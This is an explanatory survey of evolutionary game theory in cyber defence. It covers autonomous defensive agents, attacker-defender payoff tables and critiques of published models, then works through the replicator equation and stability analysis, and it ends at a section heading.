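# Evolutionary Game Methods in Cyber Defence: How Defensive Agents Choose Actions and Learn

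## Defensive agents and the idea of evolving strategies

Evolutionary game theory studies games in which strategies spread or shrink in a population according to how well they perform against the current mix of strategies. Biologists developed it to explain phenomena such as sex ratios and how animals fight. Cyber defence researchers use it to predict where a long contest between attackers and defenders will settle, and to give defensive software a rule for adjusting its own behaviour.

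### What a defensive agent does

An autonomous cyber-defence agent is software that sits on a computer or network, looks for intruders and acts against them with little or no human help. *Autonomous Intelligent Cyber-defense Agent (AICA) Reference Architecture Release 2.0* (Kott, Théron and colleagues, 2019) is a blueprint for such agents, written for a NATO research group. The agents are meant for situations where malware has already reached the computers of a military vehicle, vessel or drone, the enemy may be jamming communications, and nobody on board has the skill or time to respond. The agent can remap network ports, check whether system files have changed, plant a fake password file that raises an alarm when someone opens it, or move a suspicious file into a sandbox, an isolated area where it can run without doing harm.

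The blueprint gives the agent five functions:

- Sensing and world state identification: collecting data and working out what condition the system is in.
- Planning and action selection: drawing up possible responses and choosing one.
- Collaboration and negotiation: exchanging information with other agents, a command centre or a human operator.
- Action execution: carrying out the chosen plan and watching its effects.
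- Learning: using experience to improve all the other functions.

Evolutionary game theory is relevant to how a defensive agent selects actions and learns. Kott and colleagues split the decision into a planning step, which works out what could be done, and a selection step, which determines what must be done. The planner starts from the current state, looks up the feasible actions, predicts the states each might lead to, and repeats this to build a tree of candidate plans. The selector scores the plans against the agent's goals, weighing efficacy, speed and risk. When a parked vehicle meets a familiar and probably harmless attack, identifying the attacker matters most, so the selector chooses a plan that plants a fake password file. When a system file changes during combat, the selector chooses a short plan that restores the file from a backup.

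The learning function can be as simple as a memory of past episodes. In one illustration, the agent has just taken actions 13 and 76, and its goal is to reach a state worth at least 0.75. It finds a stored episode that began with those two actions, continued with 6 and 52, and ended in a state worth 0.83, so it plays 6 and 52. But that episode involved earlier malware, and the same moves may be worthless against an attacker who has since changed tactics. In an appendix on game theory, Martin Drašar assigns it mainly to planning and action selection, because it offers a way to reason about an opponent who is also choosing.

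Théron and Kott (2019), in *When Autonomous Intelligent Goodware will Fight Autonomous Intelligent Malware*, did not expect daily military use of such agents for another 10 to 15 years. Research has moved quickly since. *Towards a Generalisable Cyber Defence Agent for Real-World Computer Networks* (2025) describes a collaboration that British, American and Canadian defence research bodies formalised in 2024, and identifies fully autonomous cyber defence as the aim of the wider research. *COHORT* (2026) sorts existing agents into four kinds. Scripted agents run a fixed sequence of actions, planning-based agents reason over a model of the network, reinforcement-learning agents learn by trial and error, and agents built on large language models draw on knowledge from their earlier training. An evolutionary rule could in principle be used in any of these except scripted agents.

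### Games, strategies and equilibrium

In game theory, a game consists of players, the strategies available to each, and a payoff for each player under every combination of strategies. In a game over one server, defending it lowers the defender's payoff by 2 and stops every attack, so the blocking probability v, the chance that a deployed defence stops an attack, is 1. A breach lowers the defender's payoff by 10 and raises the attacker's by 3. A failed attack lowers the attacker's payoff by 1. Each cell gives the defender's payoff first.

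| | Attack | No attack |
|---|---|---|
| Defend | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| Do not defend | −10, 3 | 0, 0 |

A player with a pure strategy always takes the same action, while a player with a mixed strategy takes each action with some probability. Here, the defender defends with probability x and the attacker attacks with probability y. A best response is the strategy with the highest payoff against a given opponent or mix of opponents. A Nash equilibrium is a combination of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only their own.

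This game has no equilibrium in pure strategies, only a mixed one. If the defender always defends, the attacker does best to stay away, but then the defender does better to leave the server open, which makes attacking worthwhile again. Attacking earns 3(1 − x) − x, or 3 − 4x, which equals the zero payoff of staying away when x = 3/4. Defending always yields −2 and leaving the server open yields −10y, so the two are equal when y = 1/5. At these values, neither side can do better by changing only its own strategy.

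### Why the equilibrium is a weak guide

The defender's 3/4 depends only on the attacker's payoffs, and the attacker's 1/5 only on the defender's. To compute its own equilibrium strategy, the defender therefore has to know what a breach is worth to an attacker it has never met. If the true figure is 9 instead of 3, the equilibrium x rises to 9/10. A defender who stays at 3/4 then gives the attacker reason to attack every time, and the defender's average loss doubles from 2 to 4.

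Defenders rarely have that knowledge. Kott and colleagues write that game theory may be hard to apply in cybersecurity partly because an adversary's intentions and payoffs are difficult to model, and they note that game models commonly assume each side knows the other's intentions and payoffs. The equilibrium also depends on players correctly predicting the mix of actions their opponents will play, an assumption stated in *Communication complexity of approximate Nash equilibria* (2016). Herbert Simon criticised such assumptions in the 1950s and proposed bounded rationality, which means choosing with limited information and computation instead of always picking the best action. *Optimal Security Response to Network Intrusions in IT Systems* (2025) lists evolutionary games among the ways security researchers have modelled bounded rationality.

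Players who keep adjusting their strategies sometimes reach a Nash equilibrium without anyone having to compute it. But *Nash, Conley, and Computation* (2022) proves that in some games no process of adjustment, in continuous or discrete time, converges to one. An older theorem by Sergiu Hart and Andreu Mas-Colell is closer to a cyber defender's situation. It concerns uncoupled rules, under which a player knows her own payoffs and may see what everyone does, but does not know anyone else's payoffs. The theorem shows that for some families of games, no set of uncoupled rules reaches the equilibrium in every game.

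*Stinespring's Dilation, Universal-NOT, and Limitations of Quantum Uncoupled Learning* (2026) restates the theorem with three players in a ring, each of whom wants to choose differently from the next. In the base game's equilibrium, all three randomise evenly. Changing the other two players' payoffs can move the first player's equilibrium probability slightly away from one half without changing her own payoffs, so her learning rule is the same in all these games. Because the rule must leave her probability unchanged at each game's equilibrium, it must do so at every probability near one half whenever the other two players are at one half. If she drifts slightly from equilibrium in the base game while the others stay there, her rule therefore doesn't bring her back.

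These theorems cover only particular games, and the ring needs three players. *Communication complexity of approximate Nash equilibria* notes that several uncoupled rules do reach approximate equilibria, though its own result is that the number of rounds can grow exponentially with the number of players. One attacker and one defender may still converge, but convergence can't be taken for granted, which is a good reason to study how players adjust their strategies.

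### Maynard Smith and Price's idea

In *The Logic of Animal Conflict*, Maynard Smith and Price (1973) asked why animals often show restraint when they fight. Males of many snake species wrestle without using their fangs, and mule deer hold back when a rival exposes an unprotected flank. The accepted explanation was that restraint protects the species. Maynard Smith and Price asked whether it benefits the individual, without assuming that the animals calculate. Each animal has a strategy, contests produce payoffs, and payoffs determine how many offspring inherit the strategy.

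They looked for an evolutionarily stable strategy, one that a small number of players using another strategy cannot displace once it is common. Write E(A, B) for the payoff of strategy A against strategy B. Strategy I is evolutionarily stable if, for every alternative J, one of two conditions holds:

- E(I, I) > E(J, I), so the newcomer does worse against the crowd; or
- E(I, I) = E(J, I) and E(I, J) > E(J, J), so the newcomer ties against the crowd but does worse when it meets its own kind.

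A simulation tested the idea with five strategies, running 2,000 contests for each of the fifteen possible pairings. Hawk always fights dangerously. Mouse flees at the first dangerous move. Bully fights dangerously until the opponent fights back. Retaliator stays peaceful unless provoked, and Prober-Retaliator does the same but occasionally makes an unprovoked dangerous move. A win added 60 points and a serious injury subtracted 100. All-out aggression failed, since a Hawk averaged −19.5 against other Hawks while a Mouse averaged 19.5 against them. Against Retaliators, no strategy averaged more than another Retaliator, which scored 29.0.

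Mouse also averaged 29.0 there, though, and this tie is a bigger problem than the paper acknowledged. Retaliator and Mouse also tie against Mouse, so Retaliator fails the second condition and does not strictly meet the definition given later in the same paper. Mice can therefore drift into the population without selection opposing them. Maynard Smith and Price calculated that once Mice exceed about 7% of the population, probing becomes advantageous and Prober-Retaliator takes over. Maynard Smith and Parker (1976), in *The Logic of Asymmetric Contests*, report a further correction by two other researchers, who found that a mixture of Hawks and Bullies is also stable under the same rules, so a population's final mix of strategies can depend on its initial mix.

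Evolutionary stability is a stricter condition than Nash equilibrium. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Game Theory* (2002) illustrates the difference with a game in which two players get 2 each if both choose the first option and 1 each otherwise. Everybody choosing the second option is a Nash equilibrium, since a lone deviant gains nothing. However, the second option is not evolutionarily stable, because a lone deviant also loses nothing and two deviants who meet get 2 each. Every evolutionarily stable strategy is a Nash equilibrium, but some games, such as rock-paper-scissors, have no evolutionarily stable strategy.

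The definition also leaves out how a population's mix of strategies changes over time. Theorists add a rule for this, most often the replicator equation, under which a strategy's share grows at a rate equal to its payoff minus the population's average payoff. Neither the definition nor the equation requires genes, so both can apply to firms that copy a rival's security policy after seeing it work.

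### What a strategy share refers to

In the server game, x = 3/4 can mean either that three quarters of a large group of organisations always defend and the rest never do, or that one agent defends three quarters of the time. In a single encounter, an attacker who picks a target at random faces the same odds either way.

Maynard Smith and Price encountered this ambiguity in contests where nobody can inflict injury and the more patient animal wins. They found that no fixed waiting time is stable, but a particular distribution of waiting times is. They concluded that either the population contains animals with different fixed waiting times or each animal varies its waiting time from contest to contest. Maynard Smith and Parker warn that if only pure strategies can reproduce, and the stable mix contains more than two of them, the usual second condition is neither necessary nor sufficient for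 stability. This problem does not arise when the only options are "defend" and "do not defend", but it can once the model includes a third option.

Papers on cyber defence switch between the two readings, often without comment. Bashir, Shamszaman and colleagues (2025), in *Co-evolutionary Dynamics of Attack and Defence in Cybersecurity*, model infinite populations of attackers and defenders, and describe the frequency of attack as the attack probability of a randomly selected attacker. That is correct for a random draw, even if every individual attacker has already decided whether to attack. But they also recommend the approach to organisations deciding how to allocate resources, and for that use the choice of reading matters. *The Confluence of Networks, Games and Learning* (2021) moves in the opposite direction, starting from a learning rule for two players and relabelling the parts as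 two populations of competing types.

The practical differences are large. An attacker who probes the same organisation twice learns a great deal if each organisation has a fixed habit, and much less if each one randomises afresh. At a mixed equilibrium of a large population, defending and not defending have the same expected payoff, so the result gives a single organisation no reason to prefer either. This does not carry over to a lone agent facing an attacker who watches it, because the agent's probability of defending affects what the attacker does next. In what follows, the defence share x is the fraction of defenders who defend, and the attack share y is the fraction of attackers who attack. For a single agent, x and y are the probabilities that it defends or attacks.

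### Three uses of the word "evolutionary"

The same looseness affects the word "evolutionary" itself, which covers three kinds of work in this field.

Population dynamics track how the shares of a fixed list of strategies change. *Network Reciprocity Shapes Evolutionary Cybersecurity Dynamics* (2026), for instance, follows the long-run frequencies of four attack and defence strategies. Such a model can show which listed strategy wins, but it cannot produce one that the modeller left out. Maynard Smith and Parker pointed out at the outset that a stability result holds only against the listed alternatives.

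An evolutionary learning rule applies the same mathematics within a single agent, where nothing reproduces. The agent holds a probability for each action and raises the probabilities of actions that have brought higher rewards than its own average. According to *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026), biologists read the replicator equation as a description of reproducing types, while reinforcement-learning researchers read it as the limit of a policy update as its steps become very small.

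Evolutionary algorithms are search methods that keep a pool of candidate programs or policies, score them, discard the poor ones, and alter or recombine the good ones. Alteration can create behaviour that nobody wrote, so these algorithms can produce new defences. A coevolutionary algorithm evolves attackers and defenders together, scoring each population against the other. Evidence that such an algorithm found a good defence policy is not evidence that the replicator equation describes real attackers, or vice versa.

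### Reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning means learning a policy, a rule that maps observations to actions, by trial and error from rewards. At each step the learner observes the state of its surroundings, takes an action and receives a numerical reward, and the state changes. The learner seeks the policy that collects the most total reward over time. For a defensive agent the state might be the condition of every machine on the network, though in practice the agent sees only part of it and has to infer the rest. Kott and colleagues sketch a neural network that takes in recent actions and observations and estimates the value of each possible next action. The agent picks the action with the highest estimate, so if the estimates for three actions are 0.07, 0.023 and 0.79, it picks the third.

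Such a learner doesn't need to know the attacker's payoffs, because it treats the attacker as part of its surroundings. This stops being convenient when the attacker also learns, because the surroundings then change in response to the defence. In the 2019 blueprint, Drašar doubted whether reinforcement learning's success at arcade games would carry over to cyber defence, which had no simulator to train on, many more possible actions and a far stronger opponent. Simulators have since become available. *Towards a Generalisable Cyber Defence Agent for Real-World Computer Networks* describes the CAGE challenges, a series of simulated defence problems backed by five allied governments. In one challenge, five agents each guard a separate part of a network.

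## Writing down the attack-defence game and its payoffs

The server game used round numbers to illustrate an equilibrium. A modeller of a real security problem must decide who the players are and what each can do, then assign a value to every combination of actions, measuring money, lost working time and damaged reputation on one scale. Bashir and colleagues do this for a game in which the attacker and defender each have two actions. Later papers reuse their payoff table, so its assumptions are worth examining closely.

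### The game entry by entry

A randomly drawn attacker meets a randomly drawn defender. The game has ten parameters.

| Symbol | Meaning | Allowed values |
|---|---|---|
| w | Value of the asset, which the defender loses in a breach | Above 0, at most 1 |
| c_d | Cost of defending | Above 0, below w |
| b_d | Defender's benefit from not being breached | Above c_d, at most w |
| v | Blocking probability | Above 0, at most 1 |
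| c_a | Cost of attacking | Above 0, below w |
| b_a | Attacker's benefit from a successful attack | Above c_a |
| m | Chance of catching an attacker on an unsecured system | 0 to 1 |
| n | Chance of catching an attacker on a secured system | 0 to 1 |
| p | Penalty for a successful attack | 0 or more |
| s | Penalty for a failed attack | 0 or more |

As before, the defender's payoff comes first in each cell.

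| | Attack | No attack |
|---|---|---|
| Defend | −c_d + v·b_d − (1 − v)w, −c_a + (1 − v)b_a − v·n·s − (1 − v)m·p | −c_d + b_d, 0 |
| Do not defend | −w, −c_a + b_a − m·p | 0, 0 |

If neither side acts, both get 0. An attack on an undefended system always succeeds, so the defender loses w, while the attacker incurs c_a, gains b_a and faces an expected penalty of m·p. w and b_a can differ because the victim also loses reputation and working time, which the attacker does not gain.

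When an attacker meets a defended system, both incur their costs whatever the outcome. With probability v the defence holds, so the defender gains b_d, while the attacker gains nothing and faces an expected penalty of n·s. With probability 1 − v the defence fails, so the defender loses w and the attacker gains b_a. The attacker's expected penalty is then m·p again, although m is defined only for unsecured systems.

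Since the police rarely catch cyber attackers, Bashir and colleagues first set all the penalties to zero. They then try expected penalties of 0.1 and 0.5 and conclude that even a small chance of enforcement can have a large effect. But they vary the product of the chance and the penalty, and 0.1 is not small in a game where the most valuable asset is worth 1. If the police catch one attacker in a hundred, the penalty has to be 10 for the product to reach 0.1.

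### A benefit that needs no attack

The most important entry is the payoff for a defender whom nobody attacks. That defender receives b_d − c_d, which is always positive for the allowed values. By definition, b_d is a reward for not being breached, yet an owner who leaves a system undefended and is not attacked also avoids a breach, and gets 0.

In the server game, defence was a wasted expense once attackers stayed away, so the defender had a reason to drop it. Here, defence is profitable even without attacks, so the defender has no such reason. Bashir and colleagues drew 100,000 random games and never found a stable outcome in which nobody attacks and nobody defends, which they took as a sign that running an unsecured system is unwise. However, the allowed values guarantee this result, because a single defender in that situation always gains by starting to defend.

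One simple repair is to set b_d to 0. Another is to give b_d to every defender who escapes a breach, whether or not they defended. Under the second repair, defending lowers the payoff by c_d when there is no attack and raises it by v(w + b_d) − c_d under attack, as in a game with no benefit and a loss of w + b_d. Some firms do profit from defences that are never attacked, for instance through lower insurance premiums, but a modeller would have to show that theirs is such a case.

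The follow-up papers keep the assumption. *Network Reciprocity Shapes Evolutionary Cybersecurity Dynamics* uses the same payoffs without penalties, and in one of its examples the benefit is 1.2 for an asset worth 1. Every organisation in that paper both attacks and defends, and its payoff from a meeting is the average over the two roles. *Strategic commitments shape collective cybersecurity under AI inequality* (Bashir, Shamszaman and colleagues, 2026) returns to separate attackers and defenders and again gives the benefit in peacetime.

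### Dominance, bistability and pursuit

Only the differences between a player's own options affect how strategies spread. As *Evolutionary games on graphs* notes, the replicator equation gives the same results after a constant is added to all of a player's payoffs against one opposing action. A two-by-two game therefore comes down to four numbers, which in this game, without penalties, are:

- the gain from defending when nobody attacks, b_d − c_d;
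- the gain from defending under attack, v(w + b_d) − c_d;
- the gain from attacking an undefended system, b_a − c_a;
- the gain from attacking a defended system, (1 − v)b_a − c_a.

If either player's two numbers have the same sign, that player has a dominant action, which gives a higher payoff whatever the other player does. One of the 2026 examples has w = 0.98, c_d = 0.20, b_d = 0.79, v = 0.26, c_a = 0.41 and b_a = 0.90. Defending gains 0.59 when there is no attack and 0.26 under attack, while attacking gains 0.49 against an undefended system and 0.26 against a defended one. All four gains are positive, so every defender defends and every attacker attacks.

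In a bistable game, each player's better action depends on the other's, and two opposite outcomes are both stable. Suppose that w = 0.5, c_d = 0.25, b_d = 0.3, v = 0.2, c_a = 0.45 and b_a = 0.5, all within the allowed values. Defending gains 0.05 in peacetime and loses 0.09 under attack. Attacking gains 0.05 against an open system and loses 0.05 against a defended one. No one gains by changing if everybody defends and nobody attacks, or if nobody defends and everybody attacks. These defenders protect themselves in peacetime but stop under attack, which is implausible for a real organisation and can happen only because of the peacetime benefit.

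In a cyclic game, the players' best choices keep changing in response to each other, as in Matching Pennies, where one player wins if two coins show the same side and the other wins if they differ. An attack-defence game is cyclic if defending is worthwhile only under attack and attacking is worthwhile only against undefended systems. Bashir and colleagues require b_d to exceed c_d, which rules out the first condition, so none of their games is cyclic, with or without penalties.

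*Network Reciprocity Shapes Evolutionary Cybersecurity Dynamics* shows that the second condition requires v > 1 − c_a/b_a. The 2025 paper has a sign error in its version, c_a > b_a(1 + v), which cannot hold because c_a is less than b_a.

Cyclic games are not rare in general. Each of the four numbers can be positive or negative, which makes sixteen sign patterns. Twelve give dominance, a count that also appears in *Towards a taxonomy of learning dynamics in 2 x 2 games* (2017). Two of the other four give bistable games and two give cyclic games. In *Equilibrium Statistics and Stability in Random Two-Population and Three-Population Evolutionary Games*, Song, Duong and Han (2026) drew payoffs at random for games played only between two populations. A quarter of those games had a rest point at which both populations mix their actions, which matches the share of bistable and cyclic patterns among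 the sixteen.

### A numerical game

The next sections all use the same cyclic game. A breach costs the defender 10, defending costs 2, and the defence blocks an attack with probability 0.8. Attacking costs 2, and a successful attack brings in 6. There are no penalties and no peacetime benefit.

| | Attack | No attack |
|---|---|---|
| Defend | −4, −0.8 | −2, 0 |
| Do not defend | −10, 4 | 0, 0 |

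In the top left cell, the defender pays 2 and has a one in five chance of losing 10, so its expected payoff is −4. The attacker pays 2 and has a one in five chance of gaining 6, so its expected payoff is −0.8. Dividing every amount by ten would bring all the values into the range that Bashir and colleagues allow, except b_d, which would still be 0.

Suppose that nobody defends or attacks. Attacking gains 4, so attackers start to attack. Defending now improves the defender's payoff from −10 to −4, so defenders protect their systems. Attackers then lose 0.8 per attempt and stop. With no attacks, defenders lose 2 by protecting their systems, so they stop too, and the cycle repeats.

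With these payoffs, attacking earns 4 − 4.8x on average when a share x of defenders defend, so attackers break even at x = 5/6. Defending earns 8y − 2 more than not defending when a share y of attackers attack, so defenders do equally well either way at y = 1/4. These two shares form the game's only Nash equilibrium.

Adding a benefit of 3 for defending when nobody attacks removes the cycle. Defending then gains 1 when there is no attack and 8.4 when there is one, so defenders always defend and attackers stop attacking permanently.

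### Regulators, information sharing and stealthy attackers

*A Three-Party Evolutionary Game Model and Stability Analysis for Network Defense Strategy* (2025) adds a system administrator, a government-led regulator such as one that sets security standards for a power grid. Attack and defence can each be strong or weak, and supervision can be strict or lenient, which gives eight combinations and 24 payoffs. The strong and strict options cost money, and the model treats the cost of the others as negligible.

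An attack succeeds with probability α when the two sides are evenly matched. The probability is more than twice α when a strong attack meets a weak defence, and close to zero when a weak attack meets a strong defence. A strict administrator fines attackers and weak defenders and rewards strong defenders. Under lenient supervision, a strong attacker facing a weak defence also collects a ransom.

The fine on attackers does not directly affect their choice of attack. They cannot choose not to attack, and a strict administrator fines strong and weak attacks equally, so the fine cancels out when they compare the two. Strictness influences attackers only by removing the ransom and encouraging defenders. The game's description penalises a lenient administrator only when defence is weak, but the payoff formula applies the penalty however strong the defence is, which tilts the game towards strictness.

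Some security games leave out the attacker. In *An Evolutionary Game-Theoretic Framework for Cyber-threat Information Sharing*, Tosh, Sengupta and colleagues model firms deciding whether to join an exchange for news of breaches and patches. A firm earns G from its own security spending. When two members meet, each earns S·G − k − f, where S > 1, k is the cost of sharing and f is the exchange's fee. When a member meets a non-member, the member earns G − k − f and the non-member earns G. Joining therefore earns more than staying out once the share of members exceeds (k + f)/((S − 1)G).

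With G = 10, S = 1.5, k = 1 and f = 2, the threshold is 60%, and waiving the fee lowers it to 20%. Firms leave when membership is below the threshold and join when it is above, so this single-population game is bistable. Tosh and colleagues suggest that the exchange pay firms to join at first and charge them once membership has passed the threshold.

Their table rules out free-riding because a non-member learns nothing from a member's report. If non-members gained as much from shared patches as members do, joining would only add costs. *A Review of Attacker–Defender Games and Cyber Security* (2024) reports that in other researchers' models, firms tend to free-ride and underinvest unless a respected planner moves first. It also reports disagreement over whether sharing encourages a firm's own security spending or replaces it. *3-Way game model for privacy-preserving cybersecurity information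 exchange framework* includes the exchange and the attackers as players and counts the privacy a firm gives up by sharing.

A single payoff table doesn't suit an attacker who stays hidden for months, because the defender doesn't know which column applies. The three-party model treats such campaigns as strong attacks with a high cost and leaves out the hiding. *From Reconnaissance to Response* (Hossain and Calboreanu, 2026) instead gives the defender a probability that an attack is under way and updates it with each alert. It starts from 2% and assumes a detector that notices 90% of attacks and raises a false alarm 3% of the time. One alert raises the probability to 37.9%, while no alert lowers it to 0.21%.

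Timing also matters: the 2024 review describes attackers who stockpile zero-day vulnerabilities (flaws still unknown to the software's maker) and others who choose when to strike. Modelling these choices requires a game with many steps. In *CyGym* (2025), a simulated network, the attacker receives a reward at every step for each device it has compromised. The size of the reward depends on what the device holds and how deep the attacker's access goes. Each action, by either side, lowers the payoff of the side that takes it.

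### Where the numbers come from

Hossain and Calboreanu criticise earlier security games for using arbitrary payoffs and base their own payoffs on two incidents in 2023. MGM Resorts refused to pay a ransom, shut down its own systems and lost over $100 million. Caesars Entertainment paid a ransom estimated at $15 million.

They estimate the chance that an attack succeeds from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), an industry standard for grading software flaws. They divide an exploitability score of 2.87 by the maximum of 3.887 and get 0.739. They estimate the loss by simulating 10,000 years with ranges fitted to the MGM case, such as $80 million to $120 million in direct losses per incident. The average annual loss is $92.58 million.

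Their defender pays $15 million to isolate the network, whether or not anyone is attacking, so the game has the cyclic pattern. Isolation pays once the probability of an attack exceeds 15/(0.739 × 92.58), or 21.9%, which corresponds to y = 1/4 in the numerical game. An attack costs at most $250,000 and brings in at least $15 million. At those figures, attacking stops paying only when defenders isolate their networks about 98% of the time.

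These inputs are less reliable than they look. The $15 million is a ransom payment, which may not be close to the cost of isolating a network. The annual loss already includes the 0.739 chance of success, so the threshold formula counts that chance twice. Counting it once lowers the threshold to 16.2%. A CVSS score ranks how easy a flaw is to exploit, so dividing it by its maximum does not give a measured success rate.

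Payoffs can also come from a map of the network. *A Non-Zero-Sum Game Model for Optimal Cyber Defense Strategies* (2025) uses an attack graph, whose points are machines and whose lines are the routes between them. Each machine has a value, and each exploit along a route has a cost and a probability of success. The attacker picks the exploits with the highest expected reward, and the route determines the payoffs. This ties the payoffs to a particular network, but someone still has to supply the values and probabilities.

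These decisions often rely on expert judgement, but experts are scarce and expensive. *Structured but Fragile* (2026) therefore investigates whether large language models can support or partly replace that judgement.

Bashir and colleagues compare their results with a public dataset of attacks on organisations. Organisations with better prevention, detection and recovery suffer fewer successful attacks, as the model predicts. This supports the direction of the predicted effect, but many other models predict the same direction, and the comparison doesn't give a value for w or b_d.

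### Working with uncertain payoffs

An error in one number can change the kind of game. In the numerical game, a blocking probability v above 2/3 gives the cycle. Between 0.2 and 2/3, attacking is always the better choice, so everybody attacks and everybody defends. Below 0.2, attackers attack and defenders give up. A defender who believes that v is 0.8 when it is really 0.6 would wrongly expect attackers to retreat.

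The simplest response is to vary one input at a time. Hossain and Calboreanu find that an isolation cost of $5 million lowers their threshold to 7.3%, while $35 million raises it to 51.1%. They acknowledge that their loss estimates are capped, whereas losses from real catastrophes may follow a heavy-tailed distribution, in which rare, extreme losses dominate the average.

Other modellers include uncertainty in the game itself. In games of incomplete information, which the 2024 review surveys, both sides may lack information, since attackers may not know what a target is worth. *Beyond Best Response* (2026) considers a defender who has misjudged how the attacker chooses. The defender places decoys on a network whose vulnerabilities have CVSS scores, and the attacker is more likely to choose better targets but doesn't always choose the best one. A defence planned for such an attacker depends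 less on predicting a single move correctly.

Bashir and colleagues drew 100,000 random games and counted the outcomes. The state in which every defender defends and every attacker attacks was stable in 39.8% of them. That figure depends on the values allowed in their parameter table, so it would estimate the share for real networks only if real payoffs were distributed in the same way. Their sample contained no cyclic games, but one game in eight is cyclic when payoffs are drawn without those limits.

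Song and colleagues, two of whom also worked on the 2025 paper, show that even the way random payoffs are drawn affects the results. They studied games in which players also meet members of their own population. When they drew each payoff independently, 21.6% of games had a rest point where both populations mix their actions. When they drew the coefficients of the replicator equation directly, from the same bell curve, only 8.3% did. Two coefficients often contain the same payoff and so tend to vary together, but drawing them separately removes that correlation.

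## The replicator equation and what counts as stable

In the numerical game, attacks make defence worthwhile, defence makes attacks unprofitable, and defence then lapses. Whether these swings die down, grow or repeat forever depends on how each side adjusts. The standard way to specify that adjustment is the replicator equation, which Taylor and Jonker introduced in 1978.

### From growth rates to an equation

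Suppose that the number of defenders who use a strategy grows at a rate equal to that strategy's payoff. The whole population then grows at the average payoff, so a strategy's share grows at the difference between the two. Write f_D for the payoff from defending, f_N for the payoff from not defending, and x′ for the rate at which x changes. Then:

x′ = x(f_D − average), where average = x·f_D + (1 − x)·f_N

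Substituting the average gives

x′ = x(1 − x)(f_D − f_N)

The same steps give an equation for the attack share y. Most payoffs in the numerical game are negative, which would make the populations shrink, but this doesn't matter because only the difference between payoffs affects the shares. Defending earns 8y − 2 more than not defending, and attacking earns 4 − 4.8x more than staying away, so the game becomes

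x′ = x(1 − x)(8y − 2)

y′ = y(1 − y)(4 − 4.8x)

If half of the defenders defend and half of the attackers attack, x′ is 0.25 × 2 = 0.5 and y′ is 0.25 × 1.6 = 0.4. Over 0.01 units of time, the defence share rises from 50% to about 50.5% and the attack share to about 50.4%. The unit of time is arbitrary. Doubling every payoff doubles both rates of change, and converting the unit to weeks or years would require data on how quickly organisations change their habits.

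The equation assumes very large populations whose members meet at random. It also cannot introduce a missing strategy. If x is exactly 0, x′ is also 0, so nobody ever starts to defend, however many attacks there are.

### Finding rest points and testing them

At a rest point, both x′ and y′ are zero. This happens at the four corners, where all members of each population choose the same action, and at the mixed point x = 5/6, y = 1/4, where both payoff differences are zero. The mixed point is the Nash equilibrium found earlier.

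A population at a rest point may move away if disturbed, as a pencil balanced on its tip falls when nudged. *Evolutionary Game Dynamics* (Hofbauer and Sigmund, 2003) therefore distinguishes a weakly stable rest point, where shares that start close stay close, from an asymptotically stable one, where they also return to the point. Only asymptotic stability justifies predicting that a contest will settle, so "stable" means "asymptotically stable" below.

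The usual test asks what happens after a small push away from the rest point. The Jacobian matrix lists how much x′ and y′ change when x or y changes slightly:

| | Per unit change in x | Per unit change in y |
|---|---|---|
| Change in x′ | (1 − 2x)(8y − 2) | 8x(1 − x) |
| Change in y′ | −4.8y(1 − y) | (1 − 2y)(4 − 4.8x) |

Two numbers called eigenvalues summarise the matrix. A real eigenvalue is the rate at which a push in a particular direction grows, so a negative one means the push dies away. If the eigenvalues are a pair of complex numbers, the shares rotate around the rest point. The real part gives the growth rate and the imaginary part gives the speed of rotation. The rest point is stable if every real part is negative and unstable if any is positive.

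For a two-by-two matrix, the eigenvalues are the solutions λ of λ² − Tλ + D = 0. T is the trace, the sum of the top-left and bottom-right entries. D is the determinant, the product of those two entries minus the product of the other two. The eigenvalues add up to T.

At a corner, the top-right and bottom-left entries are zero, so the eigenvalues are the other two entries. Each eigenvalue is what one side would gain by switching to its other action. When nobody defends and nobody attacks, a defender would lose 2 by switching and an attacker would gain 4, so the eigenvalues are −2 and 4. The attack share therefore grows if it starts slightly above zero.

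| Rest point (x, y) | Eigenvalues | Type |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | −2 and 4 | Saddle |
| (0, 1) | 6 and −4 | Saddle |
| (1, 1) | −6 and 0.8 | Saddle |
| (1, 0) | 2 and −0.8 | Saddle |
| (5/6, 1/4) | i and −i | Centre |

A saddle attracts along one direction and repels along another, so almost every path eventually leaves it. The payoffs determine whether a corner is a saddle. With the peacetime benefit of 3 considered earlier, the eigenvalues at (1, 0) change to −1 and −0.8, both negative, so universal defence without attacks becomes stable.

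### The cycle in the numerical game

At the mixed point, 8y − 2 and 4 − 4.8x are both zero, so the trace is zero. The other two entries are 8 × 5/36 = 10/9 and −4.8 × 3/16 = −0.9. Their product is −1, so the determinant is 1 and the eigenvalues satisfy λ² + 1 = 0. The solutions are i and −i, where i is the square root of −1. Small disturbances therefore circle the rest point once every 2π, or about 6.3, units of time.

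Zero real parts leave the test undecided, because the Jacobian ignores small terms that could still push the shares slowly inwards or outwards. A conserved quantity settles the matter. Define

V = 4 ln x + 0.8 ln(1 − x) + 2 ln y + 6 ln(1 − y)

Changes in x alter V at the rate (4 − 4.8x)(8y − 2), and changes in y alter it at the rate (2 − 8y)(4 − 4.8x). These rates always cancel, so V stays constant. V has a single peak, at the mixed point, and falls without limit towards the edges. The shares must therefore follow a closed contour line of V around the peak.

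Suppose that half of the defenders defend and a quarter of the attackers attack. The share of attackers who attack rises to 51%, which leads more defenders to defend, until 98% do. The attack share then falls to 7%, the defence share falls back to 50%, and the cycle repeats. The shares never settle, and how far they swing depends only on their starting values. Wide loops that pass close to the corners have periods much longer than 6.3, because shares change slowly when a population is almost unanimous.

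*Evolutionary dynamics for bimatrix games* (Hofbauer, 1996) gives the general form of the conserved quantity and compares these equations to the classical predator-prey equations. In that comparison, the defenders are the predators, since their share grows when attackers are plentiful, and the attackers are the prey.

The equilibrium still gives the average shares and payoffs over a full cycle. The logarithm of x/(1 − x) changes at the rate 8y − 2 and returns to its starting value after each cycle, so 8y − 2 must average zero. The attack share therefore averages 1/4, and by the same argument the defence share averages 5/6. The average payoffs also match those at the equilibrium, −2.5 for defenders and 0 for attackers. A security planner could use the equilibrium to budget for a whole cycle, but it would be a poor forecast for any particular month. A defender who could tell the phase of the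 cycle would beat the average by defending only while more than a quarter of attackers are active.

Simulations can easily hide this behaviour. The simplest numerical method moves the shares in a straight line for a short time and then recalculates their direction. With a step size of 0.1, each step near the mixed point increases the distance from it by about 0.5%, so a loop widens by about 37% in one lap, although the true loop doesn't widen. Hofbauer advises against the usual equation solvers for this reason and recommends alternating updates, in which one population adjusts and the other then responds to the new shares.

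### Why a mixed rest point cannot be stable

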